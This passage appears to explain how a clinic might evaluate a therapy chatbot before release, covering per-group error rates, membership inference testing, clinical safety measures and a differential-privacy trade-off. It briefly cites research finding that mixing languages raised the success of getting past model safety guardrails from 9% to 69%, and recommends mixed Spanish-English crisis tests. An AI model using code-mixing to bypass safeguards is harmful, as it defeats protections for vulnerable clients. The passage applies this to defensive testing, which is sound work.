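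Before release, the clinic should measure the chatbot's error rate for each group. If the chatbot makes 20 errors in 100 test conversations with bilingual clients, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%, precise enough to distinguish it from 5%. If the clinic trained on real sessions, it should also run membership inference attacks on the finished model and report the results separately for bilingual and other clients. Sun and colleagues found that they couldn't predict from the records alone which ones would leak, so the clinic can't rely on results from another model.

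*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* proposes five more measures: whether the model follows the treatment, whether it invents clinical facts, whether it stays consistent through a long session, how it handles crises, and whether these results hold across demographic groups. A serious drop for any group counts as failing. The paper cites research in which mixing languages raised the success rate of attempts to get past a model's safety guardrails from 9% to 69%. This clinic should therefore also run its crisis tests in mixed Spanish and English. After that, it can try the chatbot with a few clients while clinicians read every message.

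Suppose the clinic trains one version with differential privacy and one without. With bilingual clients, the version without it makes errors in 8% of conversations and the version with it in 15%. With everyone else, both make errors in 5%. Differential privacy raises the overall rate only from 5.6% to 7%, but all the additional errors occur in conversations with bilingual clients. The clinic could recruit more of them and train again, or accept weaker privacy (a larger ε) and tell everyone whose sessions it uses. If neither is acceptable, it can go back to the version that never trained on their sessions.
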